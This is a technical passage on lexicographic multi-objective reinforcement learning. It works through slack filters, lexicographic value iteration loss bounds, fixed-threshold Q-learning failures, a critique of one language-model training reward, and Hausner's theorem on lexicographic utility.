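The jump can also change what the agent does one step earlier. Suppose in the previous state it can move on to the state with a, b and c, or stop and receive (8.9, 1). If it expects to choose b later, moving on is worth (8.28, 1.8), which is within the slack and better on the second objective, so it moves on. If it expects to choose c, moving on is worth (7.56, 2.7), which is outside the slack at 1.34 below the best first value, so it stops. An error in the estimate of a has therefore changed the agent's decision in the previous state, even though it takes a in neither case.

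*gTLO* (2022) describes an earlier method that maximises each objective separately, as in the last row of the table. The resulting target, (9, 2.7), doesn't depend on the filter, so the filter's switches cannot affect it. But it combines the first value of a with the second value of c, and no single action can provide both.

Li and Czarnecki use the target in the middle row. Their safety estimates come from ordinary Q-learning over the actions that the lane rule allows, so switches caused by lower-priority objectives cannot affect them. Noise in the safety estimates can still change which actions are left for the lower objectives, as the jump from 1.8 to 2.7 shows. The first value is also too high. The target of 9 is correct only if the agent takes a in the next state, but the filter will pick b, which is worth only 8.28 measured from one step earlier. The estimate leaves out what the agent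 will lose by using its slack again.

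## How small permitted losses add up over many decisions

An agent that uses its slack at every decision can lose far more in total than the slack permits at any single decision. Wray and colleagues worked out how much more for lexicographic value iteration (LVI), a planning algorithm that applies the slack filter in every state. LVI is given the transition probabilities and rewards, so its estimates contain no sampling noise and any loss comes from the filter.

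### Lexicographic value iteration

The slack for a single action choice in a single state is called the local slack, written η. Every objective except the last has its own. LVI goes through the objectives in order:

1. Allow every action in every state, and apply the Bellman equation for the first objective until its values stop changing.
2. In each state, drop every action whose Q-value on that objective is more than η below the best.
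3. Apply the Bellman equation for the next objective, taking the maximum only over the actions that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down the list. On the last objective, choose the best remaining action in each state.

If Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions that objective i may use in state s, and A₁(s) contains all of them, the rule reads

Vᵢ(s) = max over x in Aᵢ(s) of Qᵢ(s, x),

Aᵢ₊₁(s) = the actions x in Aᵢ(s) for which Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s, x) ≤ ηᵢ.

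Each objective's values must converge before the next objective's values are computed, because they determine which actions are allowed for the next objective. Lower objectives never affect the values of higher ones. Once the set of allowed actions is fixed, each pass of the Bellman equation multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique solution.

Suppose the three actions in the running example no longer end the episode. Each one gives its value vector as an immediate reward and returns the agent to the same state, and γ is 0.99. Taking a forever has a discounted return of 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 on the first objective, so the Q-values of a, b and c are 1,000, 999.2 and 998.4. With η = 1, the filter keeps a and b. Action b is better on the second objective, with a discounted return of 200 if the agent repeats it forever. LVI therefore gives the state the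 values 1,000 and 200 and makes the agent take b every time.

No policy achieves (1,000, 200). Taking b every time is worth (920, 200), which is 80 below the best value on the first objective, although the filter calculated a loss of only 0.8. The Q-value of 999.2 is correct for an agent that takes b once and a from then on, but this agent compares the same two numbers at the next step and takes b again.

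### The bound on the total loss

The total loss follows from comparing the values LVI computes with the values the agent actually gets. Write V for the computed first-objective value and V^π for the true value of the chosen policy π. In any state s,

V(s) − V^π(s) = [V(s) − Q(s, π(s))] + γ · E[V(s′) − V^π(s′)].

The term in square brackets is the loss from the current action, and the filter keeps it to at most η. The other term is the loss from all later actions. If M is the largest total loss in any state, then M ≤ η + γM, and so

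M ≤ η / (1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues reach the same result by expanding the equation into the series η + γη + γ²η + …. To keep the total loss within a slack of δ, a designer should therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, η is 0.05. A designer who mistook the total slack for the local slack and set η to 5 would permit a total loss of 500.

The guarantee is weaker for lower-priority objectives. For the second objective, the formula limits the loss relative to V₂, the best value available with the actions that survived the first filter. If that filter unnecessarily removed a good action, V₂ is too low, and the bound doesn't include the resulting loss.

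The formula also assumes the worst case, in which the agent gives up the full η at every step. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the formula in practice, and their driving example shows why designers might want to. If γ were 0.99, the example's 10 seconds of slack would allow a loss of a tenth of a second at each choice of road. The model adds 5 seconds for every stretch of road to account for traffic lights and turns, so the filter would reject a route that was equally fast except for one extra junction.

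When an episode is sure to end, a designer may prefer not to discount. The loss is then at most η times the expected number of decisions under the chosen policy. For a trip with 50 junctions, a total slack of 10 seconds would allow a loss of 0.2 seconds at each junction.

Losses also add up when the limit is a percentage. Tercan and Prabhu's "relative slacking" rule keeps every action worth more than a set share of the best value in the current state. Suppose the traveller who accepts a trip 20% slower than the fastest applies that limit at every junction. The fastest trip takes 25 minutes and has ten evenly spaced junctions, so the fastest remaining time is 25 minutes at the first, 22.5 at the second, and 2.5 at the last. The permitted detours shrink from 5 minutes to 4.5 and eventually to half a minute, but they total 27.5 minutes, so the trip can take 52.5 minutes even though no single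 choice exceeds the limit.

### Too loose for repeated choices, too strict for single ones

A large η can let the agent give up a lot on a higher objective for a small gain on a lower one, because the filter does not depend on the size of that gain. In the repeated version of the example, suppose b gave 1.001 on the second objective instead of 2. With η = 1, the agent would still choose b every time, losing 80 in total on the first objective and gaining 0.1 on the second.

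Such an agent may never finish its task. Suppose a delivery robot puts speed first and saving energy second, with a local slack of one minute and no discounting. Waiting for a minute delays the delivery by exactly one minute, so the filter allows it. Waiting uses no energy and driving does, so the robot waits. A minute later it faces the same choice and waits again. A limit on the total delay would prevent this after a few minutes, but the filter doesn't track how much slack the robot has already used.

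A safe η can be too strict. In the original example, each action ends the episode and the designer allows a slack of 1. With γ = 0.99, the safe local slack is 0.01. Action b falls short of a by 0.8, so the filter drops it and the agent takes a. But no decisions follow, so taking b would lose at most 0.8, which is within the designer's limit. Even a total slack of 5, three times the loss from taking c, gives an η of only 0.05, which still leaves only a. The designer would have to declare a total slack of 80 for the filter to keep b.

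The formula is stricter than necessary when the choice comes up rarely. If the choice recurs at every step, taking b every time loses 80, so a slack of 80 is exactly right. If it recurs only every hundredth step and nothing else affects the first objective, taking b every time loses about 1.3 in total, but the formula still requires a slack of 80.

Tuning η doesn't help when a task contains both kinds of choice. Suppose the designer allows a total slack of 1. The agent first gets a single chance to give up 0.8 on the first objective for 1,000 on the second, and then enters the state where it chooses among a, b and c forever. If η is below 0.8, the agent refuses the trade. If η is 0.8 or more, it accepts but also gives up at least 0.8 at every later step, for a total loss of 80 or more. The designer could set a large η for the first state and a small one for the rest, but knowing in advance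 where slack is worth using would require solving most of the planning problem.

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, found that policies based on local slack can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) report this result in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* and add that local slack restricts the available actions too much. In their terms, an optimal policy optimizes the last objective while keeping its total loss on each higher objective, measured from the start state, within δ.

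The single choice between a and b shows how the gap can grow without limit. With a total slack of 1 and an η of 0.01, the agent takes a and gets 1 on the second objective. If b gave a million on that objective, the optimal policy would get a million and the agent would still get 1. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how large a gap local slack causes in ordinary tasks.

### Sudden jumps in simulated tasks

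Miura and colleagues compared LVI with optimal policies on three kinds of task. They varied the slack and recorded how well each method did on every objective.

| Task | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchRescue: find a survivor on a grid and bring her to safety | short rescue time | low fuel use | none |
| RaceTrack: drive a car from start to finish | few time steps | few changes of velocity | few entries into unsafe locations |
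| Engine planning: choose a hybrid car's route and when to run its petrol engine | short travel time | low energy use | few engine switches |

SearchRescue used a four-by-four grid with one survivor at a known location. Half of the locations might hold another, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. As η grew, LVI's results jumped from one balance of time and fuel to another, while the optimal policies allowed finer trade-offs.

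On one of the three racetracks, LVI gave up no time to improve the other objectives, yet its results on those objectives did not differ significantly from those of the optimal policies. On the other two tracks, both methods had similar values, but LVI's fluctuated more as the slack changed. The researchers saw a similar trend in engine planning, which they tested with synthetic data on a map of the area between Amherst and Northampton, Massachusetts.

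The repeated version of the running example produces the same kind of jump:

| Local slack η | Action at every step | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | a | (1,000, 100) |
| from 0.8 to just under 1.6 | b | (920, 200) |
| 1.6 or more | c | (840, 300) |

No setting of η gives a loss between 0 and 80. A designer who raises η gradually and checks the true value of each resulting policy would see no effect until the first objective falls by 80 in one step. An agent that may randomise, however, can use a small total slack. With a slack of 1, it could take b with a probability of 1.25% at each step and a otherwise, for an average result of (999, 101.25).

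LVI never randomises, which accounts for some of the difference in the experiments. Miura and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to a goal, whose values are (0, −1) and (−1, 0) after costs are negated so that larger is better. With a total slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the optimal policy takes the second route 30% of the time and averages (−0.3, −0.7). A policy that always takes the same route must take the first until the slack reaches 1, and then switches completely. Jumps would therefore occur even under a total slack if the agent could not randomise.

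A comparison with the best non-random policy would separate the two causes, but that policy is hard to find. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with a proof that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large problems.

The comparison also uses the same values for η and δ, although δ limits the loss over the whole trip and η limits the loss at each decision. Miura and colleagues point out that this makes δ the stricter limit. The safe formula would not have given a better η, because their tasks have no discounting (γ = 1) and the formula then sets η to zero. The results are good evidence that η is hard to tune, but weaker evidence that LVI performs badly, since LVI came close to the optimal policies on all three racetracks.

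### How more slack on the first objective can hurt the third

Some of the fluctuation has nothing to do with local slack. With three objectives, a larger slack on the first can make the third worse even when the agent applies its slack to whole policies. Suppose there are three policies, F = (10, 4, 8), G = (9, 7, 2) and H = (8, 6.5, 9), and the slack on the second objective is 1:

| Slack on the first objective | Policies that pass the first filter | Best second value among them | Policies that pass the second filter | Choice | Third value |
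|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | F | 4 | F | F | 8 |
| 1 | F, G | 7 | G | G | 2 |
| 2 | F, G, H | 7 | G, H | H | 9 |

Raising the first slack from 0.5 to 1 admits G, which has a much better second value than F. This raises the cut-off on the second objective from 3 to 6, which excludes F. As Miura and colleagues explain, a better result on the second objective tightens the constraint under which the agent optimises the third. Raising the first slack to 2 admits H, which also passes the second filter and restores the third value.

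This matters in RaceTrack because avoiding unsafe locations is the third objective, so allowing the car more time could lead it to enter more of them. Raising the second slack as well can prevent this. With a slack of 1 on the first objective and 3 on the second, F passes both filters and is chosen. Miura and colleagues raised both slacks together, so in their tests the larger second slack loosened the second constraint while its improving reference value tightened it. They found that the optimal policies still changed more smoothly than LVI's.

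### When the priorities depend on the state

In Wray and colleagues' driving model, priorities change when the driver tires, so the model divides the states into groups, each with its own order of objectives. LVI works on one group at a time, going through the objectives in that group's order while holding the values of all other states fixed. It cycles through the groups until the values stop changing.

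State-dependent orders can produce policies that no weighted sum can. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state example where the right policy is to stay put in every state. In two of the states, a weighted sum can produce this policy only if the first objective is weighted exactly 1/3, and even then only with a suitable rule for breaking ties. In the other two, the weight has to be exactly 2/3. No single weight works for all four states, but splitting them into two groups with opposite orders and no slack gives the right policy.

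When LVI plans for an attentive driver, it assumes the car will choose slower roads if the driver becomes tired. The 10 seconds of slack therefore count from the best expected time given that later behaviour, so the expected trip could be much more than 10 seconds longer than with a car that always puts speed first.

LVI always converges within a group while the other values stay fixed, but the rounds between groups may go on forever. A small example with two states, X and Y, shows how. X puts the first objective first, Y puts the second objective first, there is no slack, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are:

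| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Y | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the agent's policy is to stay in both states, X and Y. Staying in X is worth 10 on the first objective, but moving to Y and staying there is worth 18, so the agent should move from X. Moving from X earns 5 on the second objective, so leaving Y and coming back is now worth 12.6 on that objective, while staying in Y is worth 10. The agent should therefore leave Y. But if it leaves both states every time, it earns nothing on the first objective, so it should stay in X. Once it stays in X, leaving Y earns nothing on the second objective, so it should stay in Y too, which returns it to its original policy.

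LVI repeatedly goes through these four combinations. Each change is an improvement under the order used in the state where it occurs, as in a preference cycle. But this cycle arises because the states' orders conflict, and it occurs even with zero tolerance.

Wray and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call proper partitions, which requires the group of states with the largest remaining error to converge first and then stay fixed. They prove that LVI then converges to a unique solution. Their example is a task with a goal, where the values in the group without the goal depend on those in the group that contains it. The driving model also appears to fit, since it includes attentive drivers becoming tired but not tired drivers recovering. LVI can therefore settle the values of the tired states before those of the attentive ones. In the two-state example, each state's value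 depends on the other's, so neither can settle first.

They also interpret the result as a game in which each group of states is a player. A player's payoff is its value on one objective, capped at the level that the slack guarantees. They prove that LVI's policy is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no group can raise its payoff by changing only its own actions. This reveals little about how good the policy is overall, because every group's payoff is already at its cap.

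## Fixed thresholds: a transitive order that value-based learning cannot follow

A fixed threshold stays the same whatever the alternatives are, whereas a slack filter's cut-off moves whenever the best available value changes. Fixing the threshold removes both preference cycles and menu dependence from a single decision. Sequences of decisions are harder because the threshold applies to the agent's total return, while learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate only the rewards still to come.

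### Clip, then compare

To rank value vectors by fixed thresholds, replace each value v with min(v, τ) on every objective except the last, then apply the strict lexicographic order to the results. Each of these objectives has its own τ. With τ = 9 on the first objective, the running example becomes:

| Action | Value vector | Clipped vector | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (9.2, 2) | (9, 2) | 1 |
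| a | (10, 1) | (9, 1) | 2 |
| c | (8.4, 3) | (8.4, 3) | 3 |

The agent takes b. Under the pairwise slack rule, c beat b because c's 8.4 was close enough to b's 9.2. Under the fixed threshold, c loses to both other options because 8.4 is below 9.

The proof of transitivity uses f(x), the clipped vector of option x. If f(x) ranks at least as high as f(y) in the strict order, and f(y) ranks at least as high as f(z), then f(x) ranks at least as high as f(z), because the strict order is transitive.

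The strict order also compares any two vectors, so the result is a weak order. This rules out menu dependence. If a is unavailable, the agent still takes b, whereas the slack filter switched to c.

Clipping creates some unwelcome ties. An option worth (10, 2) ties with one worth (9, 2), although it is better on the first objective and equal on the second. A designer can fix this by adding the unclipped first value as a final tie-breaker. The ranking is then a strict lexicographic order on a longer vector, so the proof still holds.

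### Thresholds that are too high or too low

The agent's choice depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold on the first objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| up to 8.4 | c |
| above 8.4 and up to 9.2 | b |
| above 9.2 | a |

If the threshold is too low, every action meets it and the first objective has no influence. If it is above 10, no action meets it, and the agent maximises the first objective, as it would under the strict order. A designer therefore has to know roughly what is attainable before setting τ. This is easiest when the task comes with a level, such as a legal limit or the amount of work a low-impact agent must complete before it should stop.

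Estimation errors also affect a fixed threshold differently from slack. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* lists sensitivity to overestimation among the problems of value-based methods, and the running example shows how it can arise. If the agent overestimates all three first values by 0.6, c appears to reach 9 and the agent takes it. The slack filter would still pick b, because errors shared by all three values do not affect it. An error in the value of a alone could change the slack filter's choice, but it does not change the fixed threshold's choice as long as the estimate for a stays at 9 or above.

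One response is to let the algorithm find the threshold. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) describes a heuristic by Hayes, Howley and Mannion that adjusts thresholds during training, for example to 90% of the highest value achieved so far. In the running example this gives 9, and the agent takes b. But if a is unavailable, the highest value is 9.2, the threshold falls to 8.28, and the agent takes c. Because the threshold follows the best value, it acts as a slack, and menu dependence returns.

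### Bins

Grouping values into bins with fixed boundaries amounts to using many thresholds instead of one. The proof above also applies to bins, with the bin number in place of the clipped value.

With bins of width 1, the order of a and b depends on where the grid starts. If the designer picks the starting point at random, a boundary falls between a and b 80% of the time, because their values are 0.8 apart, and the agent takes a. The other 20% of the time, a and b share a bin and the agent takes b. It never takes c, because a and c are too far apart to share a bin.

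Widening the bins makes two values more likely to share one, but whether they do still depends on where the boundaries fall. A designer can usually justify the position of a single threshold, whereas bins have boundaries throughout the range, most of them at arbitrary levels. Unlike a single threshold, bins still allow some tolerance when no option reaches a desired level.

### How past rewards reverse the choice

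So far the agent has made only one decision. Now suppose it has already lost 0.5 on the first objective before it reaches the state with a, b and c, and ignore discounting. Its total on the first objective will be 9.5 if it takes a and 8.7 if it takes b. Only a still meets the threshold of 9, so a now beats b. An earlier gain can change the choice too:

| Past reward on the first objective | Totals with a, b and c | Best action |
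|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9.5, 8.7, 7.9 | a |
| 0 | 10, 9.2, 8.4 | b |
| 0.6 | 10.6, 9.8, 9 | c |

These reversals are reasonable, because an agent that has used up its margin should be more careful, and one with margin to spare can pursue the second objective further. But they mean the best action in a state depends on how the agent reached it, even though the actions and their future rewards are the same.

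The strict order, weighted sums and slack avoid this problem because they compare options by their difference, which adding the same past reward to both doesn't change. An agent with slack can therefore ignore its past, but doing so lets it use its slack again at every decision. A fixed threshold limits the total loss, so an agent that respects it must track how much it has already lost. Under a fixed threshold, averaging two options with the same third one can also reverse their order, which violates the independence condition.

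The Bellman equation cannot represent these reversals. It assigns one best continuation to each state and uses that continuation's value for every route that leads there. Here, an agent that arrives without a loss should continue with b, but one that arrives after losing 0.5 should continue with a. As *gTLO* explains, the Bellman update assumes that scores add up over a sequence of rewards, and non-linear scores do not. With a threshold of 9, for example, rewards of 6 and 5 have clipped scores that add up to 11, but the clipped score of their total is 9.

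### The update of Gábor and colleagues

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) nevertheless builds on the Bellman equation. The version that Gábor and colleagues introduced clips the values while it learns them:

Q̂ᵢ(s, x) = min( τᵢ, E[ Rᵢ(s, x, s′) + γ · max over allowed x′ of Q̂ᵢ(s′, x′) ] ).

For objective i, the algorithm allows only the actions with the best clipped values on every higher-priority objective. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted clipped value of the next state and clips the result again.

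Clipping at every step gives the same value as clipping only the total if rewards are never negative and nothing is random or discounted. With a threshold of 9, rewards of 12 and 1 give 9 either way. But if the agent loses 4 and then gains 12, clipping only the total gives 8, while clipping at every step reduces the 12 to 9 before subtracting the loss, which gives 5.

Chance causes a similar error even when rewards are positive. Suppose the next state is worth 18 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 9, which meets the threshold, but clipping 18 to 9 before averaging gives only 4.5. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that, for the non-negative rewards in their example, the calculation gives only a lower bound. It therefore never accepts a policy that falls short of the threshold, but it can reject policies that reach it, so it may miss the optimal one. In a 2004 revision of their paper,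 they thank Peter Geibel for finding a problem in how the original handled this conversion.

There is a proof that repeated updates can converge to a unique result, with the objectives converging in order of importance, much as in lexicographic value iteration. The method's weakness is that the values converge to something other than the clipped total return.

Later versions of TLQ, including the one *gTLO* describes, learn unclipped values and clip them only when choosing an action. This removes the error from clipping during learning but leaves the problem with past rewards. Suppose an agent can stop and receive (8.6, 0), or pay 0.5 on the first objective to reach the state with a, b and c. With γ = 1 and τ = 9, the methods give:

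| Method | Estimated first value of continuing | Behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking whole policies by the threshold | 9.5 | continue, then take a | (9.5, 1) |
| TLQ with clipped values | 8.5 | stop | (8.6, 0) |
| TLQ with unclipped values | 9.5 | continue, then take b | (8.7, 2) |

The clipped version stops, although continuing and taking b would be better on both objectives. The unclipped version continues on the assumption that it will take a. From the state it reaches, b is worth 9.2, so it takes b instead and misses a threshold it could have met.

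### Which tasks cause trouble

Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives to explain where TLQ works. They call an objective constrained if it has a threshold, which applies to every objective but the last. They then draw two further distinctions:

- An endpoint objective gives rewards only in states where the episode ends. A path objective also gives some along the way.
- A terminating objective pushes the agent to end the episode, because an episode that ends scores higher than one that doesn't. Saving time is an example. Avoiding dangerous places is usually not, since an agent can avoid them forever.

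According to Tercan and Prabhu, Peter Vamplew's group showed in 2011 that TLQ fails when the constrained objective is a path objective. The previous example has such an objective, because the agent loses 0.5 before its final choice. If all rewards on the constrained objectives come at the end of the episode, the agent's past reward on them is always zero when it chooses, so it cannot reverse the choice. *gTLO* therefore gives end-of-episode rewards on these objectives as a condition for using TLQ, along with episodes of limited length.

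Deep Sea Treasure, the standard test task for these methods, meets the condition. A submarine moves through a grid, and the episode ends when it reaches a treasure. The constrained objective is the treasure's value, which the agent receives only at the end, and the last objective is to take few steps. TLQ solved this kind of task in the 2011 tests. It also did much better than a weighted sum on tasks where most of the good compromises cannot be selected by any weighted sum. The weighted sum did better on tasks with rewards along the way.

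Some industrial processes have the same structure. *gTLO* includes a simulation of deep drawing, in which a punch presses sheet metal into a cup. At each of five steps, the agent sets the force that holds the sheet in place. The agent receives rewards for even walls and low material use only when the cup is finished.

Endpoint rewards alone do not make TLQ reliable. Tercan and Prabhu tested it on a binary tree with five levels of choices, where each leaf holds a fruit with six nutritional values. The rewards come only at the leaves, yet TLQ failed to find the fruit that matched the given preferences. They suggest that TLQ may perform worse as the number of objectives grows. They also identify a class of endpoint tasks that it cannot solve.

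### A maze with no suitable threshold

In these tasks the most important objective is to reach a goal, and the last objective gives the agent no incentive to finish. Tercan and Prabhu use a 3×3 maze. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. In the middle row, the left and middle tiles each have a penalty of 5, and the right tile has no penalty. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

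The agent's first objective gives a reward R at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Its second objective is to avoid penalties. It can go straight to the goal in two steps and take one penalty, or make a four-step detour without any.

Suppose R = 10 and γ = 0.9. From the start, the straight route is worth 9 on the first objective and the detour is worth 7.29. If the designer sets τ = 7, both routes meet the threshold, and the detour ranks higher because it avoids the penalty. But neither version of TLQ reliably takes the detour.

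With clipped values, entering the goal is worth 7. Discounting lowers the values at earlier steps, so at the start the straight route is worth 6.3 and the detour about 5.1. Both are below the threshold, so the agent takes the straight route, which has the higher value. Lowering τ doesn't help, because it lowers all the values in proportion. Without discounting, every action is worth τ, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

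With unclipped values, the detour meets the threshold at the start. On the last tile before the goal, entering the goal is worth 10, but moving into the wall is worth 9, because the agent could still enter the goal one step later. Both values exceed the threshold of 7 and neither move incurs a penalty, so the agent can stay next to the goal forever. A threshold above 9 would make it enter the goal, but the detour would then fail the threshold at the start, and the agent would take the straight route through the penalty.

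A policy of staying beside the goal forever earns nothing on the first objective, so the fixed-threshold order ranks it below both routes. Value-based learning still produces this policy because it applies the threshold separately in each state. The value of 9 is correct only if the agent heads for the goal after moving into the wall, but the agent then delays again. The delivery robot with local slack waited forever for the same reason.

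Slack doesn't solve the maze either. The agent enters the goal only if the slack is less than 10 − 9 = 1, and it can take the detour at the start only if the slack is at least 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, where a reward ten steps away would count for less than 1% of its value. Replacing the goal reward with a penalty of 1 per step doesn't help.

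### Attempts to repair the values

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs that keep the values but change how the agent learns or uses them. One lets the agent return to the first objective when several actions are good enough on the second. When the agent is beside the goal, this would favour entering the goal over moving into the wall. At the start, however, moving into the bottom wall is worth 8.1 on the first objective, because the agent can still take the straight route afterwards, while the detour is worth 7.29. Neither action commits the agent to a penalty, so with exact values it would keep moving into the wall and never leave the start. In Tercan and Prabhu's experiments, the success of this method depended heavily on the thresholds they chose for the two objectives.

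Another repair makes the first objective's estimates more realistic by basing them on the action that the second objective would select in the next state, but this makes the estimates oscillate. Suppose τ is 7 and the agent breaks ties beside the goal in favour of the wall. The estimate for moving into the wall starts at 9, but if the agent is going to do so again, it falls to 8.1, then 7.29, then 6.56. This is below the threshold, so the agent enters the goal instead. The estimate for moving into the wall then returns to 9, and the cycle restarts. A buffer around the threshold can stop the policy from oscillating, but then the quality of the policy depends on the initial estimates.

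A larger maze shows that a uniform threshold can fail even when the second objective makes the agent finish. Four of its eleven rows contain penalties. Of these four, the rows nearest the start and the goal each have two tiles with a penalty of 5, and the two rows between them have tiles with a penalty of 4. Tercan and Prabhu consider a policy that avoids the penalties of 5 but accepts the penalties of 4. The agent can follow it by moving to the right-hand column at the start and staying there until it is level with the goal. This route takes 12 steps, compared with 10 for the straight one.

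To allow the first move to the right, the threshold has to be at most γ¹¹R. But as the agent gets closer to the goal, its remaining value rises, so it can take more detours and still meet the threshold, and it will then avoid the low penalties too. Slack has the opposite problem. A two-step delay reduces value more near the goal, where the reward is discounted less, so a slack that allows a late detour also allows all the earlier ones.

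If the threshold applies to the return from the start, the required value should rise over time. After t steps, the agent should compare the value still to come with τ / γᵗ. In the small maze with τ = 7, the requirement rises from 7 to 7.78, 8.64 and 9.60. When the agent arrives beside the goal after three steps, moving into the wall is worth only 9, which is below the required 9.60. If the agent wastes its first step, the detour will no longer meet the threshold, so the second objective gives it a reason to start the detour at once. This works only if the agent keeps track of time and learns separate values for each time step.

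### Adding past rewards to the state

The general version of this repair adds the reward received so far to the state. Arrivals with different past rewards are then different states in the Bellman equation, so the agent can learn that b is best after a past reward of 0 and a is best after −0.5.

Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this with a driver who crosses the country on toll roads. The driver's employer reimburses tolls up to a budget, so there is no reason to spend less than that. Within the budget, the driver wants to end the trip in the most pleasant city. The agent's state consists of the current city and the money left, and its reward becomes a single number:

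- During the trip, the reward is 0.
- If the driver finishes within the budget, the reward is the pleasure of the final city, which is always positive.
- If the driver finishes over the budget, the reward is the overspend multiplied by −λ, where λ is a positive constant.

Every trip within the budget therefore scores higher than every trip over it. Trips within the budget rank by pleasure, and the others by how little they overspend. This is the same ranking the fixed threshold gives. Because the reward is now a single number, standard algorithms with convergence proofs apply. If the driver also enjoys the cities along the way, the agent can collect those rewards during the trip, as long as the penalty for overspending is large enough to outweigh them all.

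The main drawback is the number of states. A map with 100 cities and 200 possible toll totals needs 20,000 states, and adding a second limited quantity with 200 possible totals raises this to 4 million. Learning can also be difficult at first. Until the agent discovers how to stay within the budget, finishing always brings a negative reward and continuing brings none, so it may learn not to finish.

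Using several thresholds also requires knowing which of them the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding them one at a time in order of importance until the task becomes impossible, or using a binary search to reduce the number of attempts. But a learning algorithm often can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is slow to learn. Partly for this reason, they also propose a method that adjusts the policy directly, without learning optimal values. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent must keep receiving its rewards after deployment, because its choices depend on an updated total of them.

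In stochastic environments, even the agent's own past may not be enough to identify the best action. Suppose a chance event adds 3 to the first objective or subtracts 1, with equal probability, before the agent chooses among a, b and c, and the first objective must average at least 9. Always taking c meets this threshold, with an average of (9.4, 3). An agent that applies the threshold to its total in each run takes c after the gain but a after the loss. It averages (10.2, 2), unnecessarily giving up a third of the second objective. After the loss, the best action depends on the gain that could have happened instead, and the agent cannot learn this from its past rewards. Tercan and Prabhu's proof avoids this issue because it compares individual trips, not averages. Ding and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty in such environments to Q-learning's local decisions, and examine changes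 to the rewards and the algorithm as possible remedies.

### A checklist reward with the wrong order

A formula that turns ranked objectives into a single reward has to preserve the ranking. *EvoIdeator (2026)* trains a language model to write research proposals, using what the paper calls lexicographic rewards. Another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and a sound method. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation, and length.

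The paper describes lexicographic reinforcement learning as a strict hierarchy in which the primary criteria come first. Its formula, however, has two cases. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number of all criteria it meets, including the secondary ones. This gives:

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
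|---|---|---|
| 5 | any number | 5 |
| 4 | any number | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

A proposal that fails two primary criteria can therefore score 7, while one that meets all nine criteria scores 5. If the model improves a proposal from three primary criteria to four while meeting all the secondary ones, its reward drops from 7 to 4. The formula is probably not a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the same two cases and explains that the full count gives the model more guidance early in training.

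The reward is a single number, so it can't produce preference cycles, but it still ranks proposals contrary to the stated priorities. A simple alternative is to multiply the number of primary criteria a proposal meets by 5 and add the number of secondary criteria it meets. There are only four secondary criteria, so they could never outweigh a primary one. If four primary criteria are enough, the designer could cap the primary count at four before multiplying, which would give a fixed threshold.

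On 96 test tasks, the trained model's proposals met an average of about 3.2 of the five primary criteria after one round of feedback, compared with 2.7 before training. But its first drafts met only about 1.5 on average, so at most 36% of them could have met four or more. If the judge used in training was about as strict as the one used for testing, the reward for most first drafts was simply the number of criteria met out of all nine, with no priority for the primary ones.

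The paper takes the trained model's weaker results on innovation and length as a sign that the priorities worked as intended. But compared with the untrained model after feedback, only the length score fell, from 0.33 to 0.18. Innovation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and writing from 0.92 to 0.99. The experiments vary the training and the written feedback but do not compare the formula with a plain count, so they can't show that its priorities caused the improvement.

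## What any tolerance must give up

The pairwise rule produces cycles, the slack filter's choice shifts with the alternatives, and past rewards can reverse a fixed threshold's ranking. A better definition of tolerance would not remove every such fault. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved a theorem describing all the rankings that meet three basic consistency conditions, and a ranking that uses a tolerance on average returns is not among them.

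### Hausner's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery because chance decides which of its possible runs occurs. The first two conditions, completeness and transitivity, together make the agent's ranking of lotteries a weak order. The third, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries p and q with the same lottery r, at the same probability, leaves their ranking unchanged.

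The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. On tails the agent gets r, and on heads it gets p or q, whichever it chose beforehand. Its choice makes no difference on tails, so it should choose whichever of p and q it prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms in the 1940s, also required a fourth condition, continuity. If p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r must be exactly as good as q. They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, its utility.

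A strict lexicographic order breaks continuity. It ranks (10, 1) above (10, 0) and (10, 0) above (0, 0), but no mixture of (10, 1) and (0, 0) ties with (10, 0), because even a tiny chance of (0, 0) brings the mixture's first value below 10 and ranks it below (10, 0). According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947.

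Hausner dropped the continuity assumption and showed that an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and independent exactly when the agent compares lists of linear utilities lexicographically. A utility is linear when a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A list with one entry gives ordinary expected utility.

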